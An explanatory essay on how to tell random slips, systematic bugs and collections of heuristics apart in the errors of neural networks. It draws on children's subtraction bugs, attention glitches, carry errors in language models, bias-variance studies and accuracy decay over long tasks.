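# Telling random slips from faulty procedures in the errors of neural networks

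## Three explanations of a network's errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Suppose a network has learned arithmetic, or some other task that people do in definite steps, and gets most problems right but some wrong. It may be using a correct general method whose steps sometimes go wrong, or a method with a definite fault in it. Or it may have no general method, only many narrow rules that together cover most cases.

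The three explanations lead to different expectations about new problems. A sound method that occasionally misfires should still work on longer numbers, though less accurately. A faulty method will keep failing on the same class of problem, and narrow rules may fail on problems outside the range of the training examples. Researchers can look for the method inside the network, but this is slow, while wrong answers are easy to collect. Around 1980, psychologists began using children's subtraction to study how much wrong answers alone can reveal.

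### One subtraction problem

American schools teach pupils to subtract column by column from the right. Brown and VanLehn (1980) wrote this method out as twelve rules in *Repair Theory*. Solving 63 − 29 this way takes four arithmetic operations. The 3 in the units column is smaller than the 9 below it, so the pupil borrows, reducing the 6 in the tens column to 5 and adding ten to the 3 to make 13. Then 13 − 9 gives 4 and 5 − 2 gives 3, so the answer is 34.

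Some pupils answer 46 to 63 − 29 because they never borrow. In each column they take the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, so they calculate 9 − 3 = 6 and 6 − 2 = 4. Brown and VanLehn called this error Smaller-From-Larger and derived it by deleting the rule for when to borrow from the correct method. Without that rule, the pupil gets stuck when the top digit is too small, and swaps the two digits to continue. This procedure involves no chance, so a pupil who follows it will answer 57 to 81 − 38 and will be right on every problem that needs no borrowing.

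Another pupil knows the method but this time forgets to reduce the 6. The units come out as 4, the tens as 6 − 2 = 4, and the answer is 44. On the next problem the same pupil borrows correctly.

A third rounds both numbers to the nearest ten and subtracts, instead of working column by column, and gets 60 − 30 = 30. This shortcut is exact whenever the two numbers end in the same digit, because rounding then shifts both by the same amount. It fails here because the last digits differ.

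| Way of working | 63 − 29 | 81 − 38 | 57 − 23 | 74 − 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | 34 | 43 | 34 | 40 |
| Correct method, one forgotten reduction on the first problem | 44 | 43 | 34 | 40 |
| Never reducing the next column after a borrow | 44 | 53 | 34 | 40 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 46 | 57 | 34 | 40 |
| Rounding to tens | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Two pupils answer 44 to 63 − 29 because neither reduced the 6 to 5 after borrowing. The first forgot to do it this once, while the second follows a procedure that lacks this step, an error that Brown and VanLehn also found in real pupils. Their answers to this problem are identical, but on another problem that requires borrowing, the first pupil would probably answer correctly and the second would repeat the error.

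A *step* is one operation of a procedure, such as finding the difference in one column. A *slip* is a single error in carrying out a procedure. A *bug* is a specific fault in the procedure itself, which gives a wrong answer whenever a problem has a certain feature, called the bug's *trigger*. For Smaller-From-Larger, the trigger is a column with the smaller digit on top. A *noisy algorithm* is a correct general procedure in which each step has some chance of a slip. Slips and bugs are both relative to a procedure, so the same 44 is a slip if someone is using the correct method, but the expected result if they are using the procedure without the reduction.

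A *collection of heuristics* is a set of narrow rules, each valid for some inputs, that together take the place of a general procedure. Suppose a network has one rule that favours answers between 25 and 35 for this pair of numbers, another that favours even answers when both numbers are odd, and a third that favours a final 4 when the units column has a 3 above a 9. Together they leave only 34. If the third rule responds weakly to this pair, then 26, 28, 30 and 32 also remain possible, and the network may well write 32. No step of a subtraction method went wrong, because the network was not using one.

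### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Much of the evidence comes from language models, which are neural networks that take a stretch of text and give a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or one or more digits. Generating text means picking a token, adding it to the end and repeating. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and other components transform the information at each position. The intermediate numbers this produces are called the network's activations.

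None of those numbers is labeled "borrow". So the claim that a network implements an algorithm has to mean roughly that, for each quantity the algorithm tracks, some part of the activations holds that quantity, and the network's output depends on that part in the way the algorithm's output depends on the quantity.

The second half of that definition is harder to meet. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models problems of the form a − b and found that for most of them, accuracy fell sharply when b was the larger number. OLMo-2-13B got 3.7% of these problems right, but 95.6% if we ignore missing minus signs. This is about as close as a language model comes to Smaller-From-Larger. The researchers then took three models that got fewer than a tenth of these problems right and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read one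 fact from a model's activations. The probes recovered the sign of the answer at least 99% of the time, even though the models usually left it out of their answers. Successfully probing for a quantity is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

Intervening on a component can show whether the network uses it. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on one problem, replaces a single component's activation with its value from a second problem, and measures how far the probabilities move from the first answer towards the second. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this with prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" to find the components that matter for arithmetic. Based on what they found inside those components, they attributed the arithmetic of the language model Llama 3 to a collection of heuristics.

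Researchers can also intervene on a single variable of a candidate algorithm. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, so that the carry into a column could be 0, 1 or 2. They averaged the activations for cases with a carry of 1 and an output digit of 4, did the same for a carry of 2 and an output digit of 5, and pushed other activations along the line between the two averages. The model's digit switched from 4 to 5. This is weak evidence that the model uses a carry, because the two averages differ in the digit as well as the carry, and the push came at the last layer. Two other findings are stronger evidence. An activation's position along the line tracked how close the columns to the right had come to producing another carry, and wrong answers near the boundary flipped under a smaller push than secure ones. Qwen3-4B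 seems to represent something like a carry and use it, though Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the full computation.

### Slips and bugs in people

The word "slip" comes from the psychology of everyday mistakes. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. He sorted roughly a thousand of them, such as pouring orange juice into the coffee cup beside the glass, or meaning to drive to the fish shop and arriving home without fish. He left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. By this definition, someone who does exactly what they meant to do has not made a slip, even if they are wrong. For a network, a slip can be defined without reference to intentions, as a departure from the network's procedure.

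Brown and VanLehn looked for errors that were not slips, using computer programs to search thousands of pupils' tests. They accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to a whole test, predicting both which problems the pupil would get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They acknowledged that unsystematic errors also occur, and for these they cited Norman's earlier report, *Slips of the mind and an outline for a theory of action*.

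A whole test is much better than a single answer for telling slips from a faulty procedure. Suppose a pupil knows the correct method but forgets the reduction in one borrow out of ten. On a problem with one borrow, this pupil has a 0.1 chance of giving the same answer as a pupil who never reduces. On a test with six such problems, the chance of matching on all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, if the lapses are independent. The chance is a good deal higher if the lapses cluster because the pupil is tired or distracted.

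*Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that 76 bugs had been found in subtraction by then. It gives 7 − 3 = 5 as an example of a slip, and notes that slips are commonly attributed to noise in the human information processor because experts make them too. If a pupil has a bug and makes no slips, the pupil's answers match those of the faulty procedure digit for digit. But real pupils have both bugs and slips, and under the whole-test rule one slip is enough to hide a bug. Later statistical models addressed this problem by fitting a rule and a slip rate together.

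Children's bugs also turned out to be less consistent than the name suggests. VanLehn prints the test of one pupil who had apparently learned borrowing only from two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost. On longer problems these can be different columns, and the pupil sometimes borrowed from the leftmost column, sometimes from the correct one, and sometimes not at all. VanLehn attributes this to a single stable gap in the procedure, which the pupil patched differently from one problem to the next. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken the errors for carelessness.

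### The argument from scattered errors

With this vocabulary it is possible to set out an argument that comes naturally to anyone who looks at a network's mistakes.

1. A system that runs a general algorithm for a task either makes no errors or, if the algorithm is faulty, makes regular ones.
2. This network's errors are scattered, with no evident rule for which problems it gets wrong.
3. So the network is not running a general algorithm.
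4. What remains is a collection of heuristics.

Parts of this argument have been published. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama 3's imperfect accuracy with the "theoretical robustness" of a genuine algorithm, which is close to the first premise, although they base their own conclusion on what they found inside the network. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found carrying errors that look largely like independent random failures, and still concluded that language models lack reliable implementations of addition. They may be right that the implementations are unreliable, but concluding that there is no algorithm would take a further step.

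The first premise seems plausible because ordinary computers execute each instruction exactly, so a wrong answer nearly always points to a fault in the program. The premise therefore depends on the machine as well as the algorithm, and it fails when the hardware is inexact. If each of the four operations in 63 − 29 misfires independently with probability 0.02, the chance that all four go right is 0.98 to the fourth power, or about 0.92, so about eight in a hundred problems of this form should come out wrong. All hundred need the same four operations, and no feature of the digits distinguishes the problems that fail. The errors are scattered even though the procedure is correct, fully general, and the same on every problem.

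A network has many opportunities to misfire in this way, because its activations hold many quantities at once with limited precision and its output is a choice among probabilities. One would therefore expect scattered errors from a noisy algorithm, but a large collection of heuristics with gaps in odd places might also produce them. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first, and scatter, without further detail, is about as likely under both. The fourth line of the argument also has a weakness, since VanLehn's pupil shows that a faulty procedure can also produce errors with no obvious rule.

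Regular errors don't prove there is a bug, because slips need not be evenly spread. Norman observed that slips form patterns, and that a given slip tends to occur when the circumstances favor it. For example, a person who had recently been playing cards counted photocopies "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". The habit of counting cards could take over at ten and hardly anywhere else.

Wen and colleagues describe the same thing in Qwen3-4B, with numbers. For each column of a sum they define a carry potential Φ, the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. Their hypothesis is that the network works from an imprecise estimate of Φ and rounds that down instead:

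estimated carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The network applies the right rule to a noisy estimate of Φ. If Φ is 1.5, the estimate has to be off by half a unit to change the carry. If Φ is 1.98, an error of 0.02 is enough to turn a carry of 1 into 2. Wen and colleagues fitted σ to 10,000 sums and got about 0.05. With that value, the formula gives an error probability of about a third when Φ is 1.98 and almost zero when it is 1.5. The measured rates of off-by-one errors do rise when Φ is near a whole number and fall in between, and the formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in them.

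These errors resemble a bug triggered by a particular condition, but they occur less consistently. Nearly all are off by exactly one, and they are concentrated in columns that only just produce or only just miss a carry. A bug produces its wrong answer every time a problem meets the condition, whereas in this model the chance of error never rises much above one half, even when Φ is exactly a whole number.

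Regular errors can also fall short of a bug if only their position is predictable. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied additions whose answers have more digits than the numbers added. When the model received its digits in groups counted from the left, it always got the fourth digit of such answers wrong, a pattern they called "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm". There may be such an algorithm, but the digit the model wrote in that place was largely haphazard, with only a slight preference for being off by one. Brown and VanLehn would not have accepted this as a bug, since a bug has to predict the digits. One faulty step in an otherwise sound procedure would fit the pattern at least as well. Nor does regularity show that the model has a general procedure, because the rounding shortcut also produces perfectly regular errors.

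Telling the explanations apart requires more exact descriptions than "scattered" or "regular", and four statistics provide them. The first is how accuracy changes with the number of steps a problem needs, since each further step gives a noisy algorithm another chance to slip. The second is whether features of the input, such as a smaller digit on top, predict failure among problems with the same number of steps. The third is the value of the wrong answer. For 63 − 29, for example, 46 and 44 are both wrong but point to different causes. The fourth is whether the same error returns when the same network is given the same problem again.

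## Two meanings of a random error

Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed, and the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences. If the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, chance plays no part. A network that wrongly answers 44 to 63 − 29 under this rule will give the same answer each time the question is repeated. Researchers still describe some errors of such networks as random, and the word can mean two different things.

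An error is *unrepeatable* if it can disappear when the same network gets the same problem again. It is *unpredictable* if none of the features a researcher has listed shows in advance that the network will fail on the problem. An error can be repeatable but unpredictable, like the thousandth digit of π, which is the same every time someone calculates it but which nobody can guess from its position.

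In a fully deterministic network, an algorithm can be noisy only in the sense that its errors are unpredictable. A step with a slip rate of 0.02 fails on about two problems in a hundred, and it fails on the same ones if the problems are run again. The noise term ε in Wen and colleagues' model of carries works the same way. Under greedy decoding, each sum has a fixed ε, and the normal distribution describes how ε varies across sums.

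### Measuring repeatability and predictability

Suppose a network gets 80 of 1,000 problems wrong. Let q be the probability that it gets a particular problem wrong on any one run. If q is 0.08 for every problem, the network will get only about six of those 80 wrong again on a second run. If q is 1 for 80 problems and 0 for the others, it will get all 80 wrong again. A researcher cannot tell these cases apart from a single run. In general, the chance that an error returns on a second run is the average of q² divided by the average of q.

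Anyone who has the weights can predict every error of a deterministic network by running it, so an error can be called unpredictable only relative to the features a researcher considers. Qwen3-4B's carry errors look scattered to someone who knows only how many digits the numbers have, but much less so to someone who works out the carry potential.

One equation holds both ideas. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, let e be the overall error rate, and sort the problems into groups that share the same listed features. The variance of the score is e(1 − e), and it has three parts:

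e(1 − e) = variance of the error rate between groups + average variance of q within groups + average of q(1 − q)

The variation in errors has three parts. The first is what the features predict. The second comes from differences between problems that persist from run to run but that the features don't capture. The third is variation between runs of the same problem. With only one run per problem, a researcher can estimate the first part but cannot separate the other two.

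### Sources of unrepeatable errors

Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. Many services draw each token at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the top one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the right digit has a probability of 0.95 and a single wrong digit has 0.05. Sampling then produces an error one time in twenty, although the network's top choice is correct. At temperature 0.5, the odds in favour of the right digit rise from 19:1 to 361:1. Temperature 0 denotes greedy decoding.

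Answers from hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Services process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of addition to suit the batch size. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), the resulting differences in the last bits can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. The computation can be deterministic for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, but users do not control which batch their request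 joins.

These tiny differences add up over long outputs. In the lab's demonstration, described in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to the language model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, which first differed around the 103rd token. When the researchers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Replacing 16-bit numbers with more precise 32-bit ones also nearly eliminates the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which compares greedy decoding across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. An error that comes and goes at temperature 0 is therefore a sign that two tokens had nearly equal scores, and it could arise in a sound procedure or a faulty one.

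### Sources of unpredictable errors

Other sources of error, such as soft attention, give the same result on every run. An attention head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. No weight is exactly zero, so a head that should copy from one position also copies a little from all the others.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, give a limit on how well a head can concentrate. If the scores lie between −σ and σ, the largest possible weight on a single position in a text of T tokens is

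1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−2σ))

With σ = 3, an attention head can put 96% of its weight on one of 16 tokens but at most 44% on one of 512. The network can still avoid errors by learning to ignore what it copies from irrelevant positions. But if several positions hold the same kind of information, the wrong ones can outweigh the right one.

Interference is another source. A network that needs to track more features than it has neurons can represent each feature as a pattern across many shared neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network adds the arrows of all the features present and measures how far the sum extends in that feature's direction. A feature on its own reads as 1. The reading drops to 0.5 if a second feature is present, and to 0 if all three are. A threshold of 0.4 therefore identifies the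 features correctly in every combination except all three together. In a real network with thousands of overlapping features, the combinations that cause errors may not correspond to anything a person would think to list, but they cause the same error every time.

### Four combinations

An error can be repeatable or not, and predictable or not, which makes four combinations. In the table, each kind of error has an overall rate of 8%. The three middle columns show how the variance splits according to the equation above.

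| Kind of error | Predicted by the features | Repeatable but missed by the features | Varies between runs | Of 80 errors, expected to return on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug whose trigger occurs in 8% of problems | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| A glitch on 8% of problems, unrelated to any listed feature | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| A sampling slip, equally likely on every problem | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6 |
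| A bug that appears on half of the runs, with a trigger in 16% of problems | 46% | 0% | 54% | 40 |

Smaller-From-Larger is a repeatable and predictable error, since it occurs every time the top digit is smaller than the bottom one. When the correct token has a probability of 0.95 but random sampling picks another, the error is neither repeatable nor predictable. The two mixed cases are less familiar. Small transformers can make errors that are repeatable but unpredictable, and schoolchildren can make errors that follow a rule but do not repeat reliably.

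### Glitches in a one-bit memory

Liu and colleagues set their networks a task that requires remembering a single bit. A sequence in the flip-flop language consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction w means write, i means ignore, and r means read. After a read, the correct procedure is to find the most recent write and copy its bit, so "w 1 i 0 i 0 r" must continue with 1. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can follow this procedure.

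Their standard transformer was larger, with six layers and 19 million weights, and they trained 500 copies of it from different random starting points. The training sequences were 512 symbols long. Apart from the fixed first and last instructions, each instruction was an ignore with probability 0.8 and a write or a read with probability 0.1 each. On new sequences of this kind, nearly every network that had finished learning got all 26,508 reads right, so their true error rate is probably below about one in 9,000.

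The transformers made sporadic errors on sequences that were possible but rare in training. Liu and colleagues built a sparse test set with 98% ignores and a dense one with 10%, each containing about 350,000 reads. Errors occurred on both sets, and the researchers named them attention glitches. The number of glitches varied widely between copies of the same model and between stages of a single training run.

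For comparison, an LSTM with 133,000 weights made no errors on either test set in any of 100 training runs, with one twentieth as many training steps as the transformer. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory of fixed size forward. It updates this memory at each symbol, while a transformer has to search all the earlier symbols for the relevant write. The task is therefore easy for an LSTM and awkward for a transformer, even though both can represent the solution.

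Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for a remedy. Randomly blanking out parts of the input representation during training cut the errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold. Penalising heads for spreading their attention also helped, but some of the sharpened heads then attended strongly to the wrong write. Including both sparse and dense sequences in the training data worked best, but even then only 6 of 25 networks made no detectable error.

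The errors are repeatable because the bit that the network scores higher is a fixed function of the sequence, unless the two bits are almost tied. Whether they are unpredictable depends on the features considered. The kind of sequence helps predict them, since the networks made almost no errors on ordinary sequences. Liu and colleagues also looked at the distance between the read and the last relevant instruction, and for one standard model they found wrong answers spread over many distances. They describe this as a quick check, and more features might predict the errors better.

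We can find such features by looking inside the network. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer with a single head on sequences of 500 symbols and tested it on a sequence of 834. Early in the sequence, the head correctly attended to the last write. Its attention drifted further along, and by the end it attended only to recent positions that held no write, so position predicts the failure well in this case.

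The pattern of errors also rules out a simple heuristic. A network that used only the last few symbols would have to guess whenever the last write was further back, and it would do well on dense sequences, where the last write is nearly always close. The transformers got most distant reads right but still made errors on dense sequences. They must have been doing something closer to finding the last write, so it is reasonable to regard the glitches as slips. If so, a slip can recur every time the network is given the same problem, and repeatability alone does not show that an error comes from a bug.

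### Bug migration

Children's errors can follow a rule without being repeatable. Brown and VanLehn describe pupils who had one bug on a subtraction test and a different one on a second test a few days later, which they call bug migration. Only some bugs can turn into each other. For example, pupils moved in both directions between the bugs Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero.

Brown and VanLehn attribute this to a gap in the pupil's procedure, like that of the pupil in the previous section who handled borrowing in three ways. They call getting stuck at the gap an impasse, and the improvised way past it a repair. Different repairs to the same impasse produce different bugs, so if the gap stays while the repair changes, a pupil should move only among the bugs that belong to that impasse. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn reports that a later study (1982)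 confirmed the prediction that certain bugs would replace others over short periods.

The pupil who handled borrowing in three ways migrated within a single test. In the twelve answers for which VanLehn identifies the repair, the pupil skipped the reduction on three problems, then borrowed from the correct column on two, then borrowed from the leftmost column on seven. If the pupil had chosen a repair at random for each problem, with the same totals, the chance of three unbroken blocks would be about 1 in 1,300. The pupil seems to have kept each repair for a while and then switched.

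Someone who knows the gap in the pupil's knowledge can predict which problems will cause trouble and narrow the answers down to three, but cannot say which of the three the pupil will give. The evidence that these errors are unrepeatable is indirect, because the pupil never saw the same problem twice, only different problems that led to the same impasse. The pupil also made four ordinary slips on the same test.

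### Bias and variance

Language models can answer the same question many times, so researchers can measure repeatability directly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers to each question to find out whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different attempts. Their models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

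They split the error on each question into two parts, bias and variance. For a multiple-choice question, write the correct answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, and write each of the model's answers in the same way. Squared bias is the squared distance between the correct list and the average of the model's answers. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and their own average. The two add up to the total error, and the measure that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence is

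error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of total error over all questions)

A value of 0 means the model's errors are perfectly consistent, and a value near 1 means almost none of the error is consistent. The researchers used another version of the split, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, for most of their multiple-choice results, but they found the same patterns with both versions.

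When each question has just one tempting wrong option, error-incoherence is the chance that an error does not recur on a second run. If the model picks that option with probability q, the total error is 2q, the squared bias is 2q² and the variance is 2q(1 − q). Over all questions, error-incoherence is then 1 minus the ratio of the average of q² to the average of q, and that ratio is the chance that an error recurs.

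Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote before answering. On science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. For Qwen3 on the science questions, the rise was nearly the same at every model size, even though the larger models made fewer errors.

If longer reasoning only gave a model more steps in which to slip, error-incoherence would fall. Suppose a model makes only slips and has the same q on every question of a given length. Its error-incoherence is 1 − q. If q grows from 0.1 on short questions to 0.4 on long ones, error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, because more frequent errors are also more likely to recur when the model answers the same question again. The observed rise suggests that the mix of errors changes, and that settled mistakes, which the model makes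 every time, may be a larger share of the errors on questions that need little reasoning.

Models also reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a case for any of them, and this would be a property of the question and not of the model. Error-incoherence can rise in this way without a change in accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same wrong choice has an error-incoherence of 0.60. If its wrong answers spread evenly over three options, the figure is 0.73.

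Another critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to the word "incoherence". A model with very little variance and even less bias has an incoherence close to 1, although it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. In the comments, a co-author of the study agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

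In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They started each transformer from 4,096 different points and used greedy decoding, so a repeated run from the same point would end in the same place. The variance in this experiment is therefore the spread of end points across different starting points. The larger transformers reduced their bias faster than this spread. Unlike the multiple-choice results, which concern errors that differ from run to run, this result concerns errors that differ from problem to problem.

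### Variance without slips

High variance can come from switching between procedures as well as from slips. Suppose a network uses the correct subtraction method on half of its runs and Smaller-From-Larger on the other half. It answers 63 − 29 with 34 or 46, equally often, and its error-incoherence on that problem is 0.5. A noisy algorithm that slips half the time and always gives the same wrong answer when it does has the same score. But the first network carries out both procedures without slipping and varies only in which one it uses.

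Something similar may happen in real models. Hägele and colleagues illustrate high variance with a safety question about being disconnected, to which Sonnet 4's answer switches between option A and option B on almost every attempt. Counting the A's and B's does not show whether the switching comes from random slips in a single line of reasoning or from two lines of reasoning that each lead reliably to their own answer.

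Other observations can distinguish a network that alternates between procedures from one that runs a noisy algorithm. The alternating network makes errors only on problems with a smaller digit on top, and its wrong answers are always the ones Smaller-From-Larger gives. The noisy algorithm also makes errors on problems without borrowing, and its wrong answers vary.

Another test is to put two problems in the same prompt, say 63 − 29 and 81 − 38. If the network chooses one procedure per run, and chooses a faulty one half the time, it will get both answers right on half the runs and both wrong on the other half. If it makes independent slips at the same rate, both answers will be wrong on only a quarter of runs, and exactly one will be wrong on half the runs. The bias-variance study did not measure this kind of consistency within a single transcript, according to an author's reply to criticism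 of the study. Consistency matters because it revealed the migration in VanLehn's pupil, whose errors came in blocks. The test fails, however, if the network chooses a new procedure for each problem.

### Repetition, rewording, retraining and voting

Repeating a problem under greedy decoding, with a fixed order of addition, can't show whether the procedure is faulty, because every error recurs. Repeating it with sampling shows how much probability the network gives to other answers. If it answers 46 to 63 − 29 in all 30 runs, a sampling slip is very unlikely, but a glitch like those in the flip-flop task remains possible. Thirty runs can also miss rare errors, since an error with a probability of 0.05 has about a one in five chance of never appearing. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not necessarily for each question.

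Changing a problem slightly can expose a glitch that repeating it cannot. The change should alter the network's activations but keep the steps of the problem the same. In the flip-flop task, a researcher could switch a bit that follows an ignore instruction, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. In subtraction, the researcher could reword 63 − 29 as "take 29 from 63" or use the closely related problem 73 − 39. If an error depends on an unlucky combination of features, a small change will often remove it. Smaller-From-Larger persists through both changes, and its answer to 73 − 39 is 46, the same as its answer to 63 − 29.

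Rewording a question can also change which procedure the network uses, so an error that disappears is weaker evidence than one that survives. Hägele and colleagues asked each of their science and general-knowledge questions with ten different sets of worked examples before it, and drew three answers with each set. The variance they measured therefore combines the effects of sampling and of changing the context.

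Retraining a network from a new seed (new random starting weights or a new order of training examples) shows whether an error is specific to one set of weights. Liu and colleagues varied these separately and found that both affected how well the flip-flop networks did on rare sequences. An error that returns on the same problems after every retraining probably comes from the training data or the architecture.

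An error that does not recur across networks could still be a bug, because each network may have learned a different faulty procedure. Similarly, VanLehn reports that the pupils in his sample all used textbooks that introduced borrowing with only two-column problems, yet only six of the 375 pupils with bugs always borrowed from the leftmost column, which is the correct column to borrow from in those problems.

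In majority voting, a researcher collects several answers to the same problem and keeps the most common one. If each answer independently has an 8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three out of five are wrong is about 0.45%, so voting greatly reduces the error rate. It helps even more when slips lead to different wrong answers, because these split the vote against the correct one.

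Hägele and colleagues tested a related method with o4-mini on the science questions. They collected 320 answers per question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as it is for any average of independent measurements, and bias stayed the same. Voting can remove more error than averaging because it discards the minority answers. If a model is right 92% of the time, the average of its answers still gives 8% probability to the wrong option, but a large enough vote almost always picks the right one.

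Majority voting removes errors only if they are independent and in the minority. Five greedy runs of the same network on the same problem give the same answer, so voting among them can't remove a repeatable glitch. Removing it would require voting among answers to reworded versions of the problem or answers from retrained networks, and even that would not remove a bug shared by all the runs.

Success at voting also does not prove that the errors were slips. A network that uses a faulty procedure on 40% of its runs has an error rate of about 2% after a majority vote over 101 runs, even though none of its errors are slips. If it uses the faulty procedure on 60% of its runs, the same vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

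## How accuracy falls as the number of steps grows

Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about ten times as many steps as adding two 10-digit numbers, so a noisy algorithm has ten times as many chances to slip. Its accuracy should fall with length at a rate that depends on how often it slips. Researchers can measure this fall by running each problem once. The number of steps can also depend on something other than length. For example, a network that undoes a shift cipher by moving each letter back one place at a time takes more steps when the shift is larger.

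### What independent slips predict

Suppose each step of a procedure goes wrong with the same probability p, the slips are independent, and one slip is enough to spoil the answer. The answer is right only if all n steps are right, so

accuracy = (1 − p)^n

If the slip rate p is 0.01 per step, accuracy is 90% at 10 steps and 37% at 100. The logarithm of accuracy is n log(1 − p), where n is the number of steps, so a plot of log accuracy against n is a straight line that starts at zero, and its slope gives the slip rate. Every additional step multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so accuracy has a half-life, which is about 69 steps when p is 0.01.

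The same assumptions determine where the first error is likely to fall. The chance of getting i steps right and then slipping is p(1 − p)^i, so first errors become rarer at later steps. With p = 0.01, 9.6% of attempts first go wrong in steps 1 to 10, but only 3.9% in steps 91 to 100, because fewer attempts reach step 91 without an error. The hazard, which is the chance of slipping at a step after getting all earlier steps right, is p at every step.

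Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

n = ln s / ln(1 − p)

Cutting the slip rate from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of a single step, but it raises the half-life from 69 steps to 693. The formula can also estimate a model's slip rate from the length of task it can handle at a given accuracy. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up and add a list of numbers in one reply, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Assuming a constant slip rate, that implies a rate of about one in 10,000.

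The hazard may also change from step to step. If h₁ is the hazard at step 1, h₂ at step 2 and so on, then, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out,

accuracy = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This holds whatever causes the errors, as long as no error can be undone. The downward line of log accuracy steepens if the hazard rises with the number of steps and flattens if it falls.

### Slips that cancel

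In some tasks a later slip can undo an earlier one. Suppose a network reads a list of bits and keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which is called the parity. A slip flips the record, and another slip flips it back. Let aₙ be the probability that the record is right after n steps. It will be right after the next step if it is right now and the network does not slip, or if it is wrong now and the network does:

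aₙ₊₁ = aₙ(1 − p) + (1 − aₙ)p

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives aₙ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(aₙ − ½). Each step therefore shrinks the distance from ½ by the factor 1 − 2p. The record starts out right, so

accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

With p = 0.01, accuracy is 91% at 10 steps and still 57% at 100, and it never falls below one half.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive the equivalent formula for a record with four possible values. If a slip is equally likely to produce any of the three wrong values, accuracy is ¼ + ¾(1 − 4p/3)^n, which gives 45% at 100 steps with the same slip rate. As the number of possible values increases, accidental corrections become rarer and accuracy gets closer to the 37% of the basic formula. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues chose numbers between −99 and 99 for their sums.

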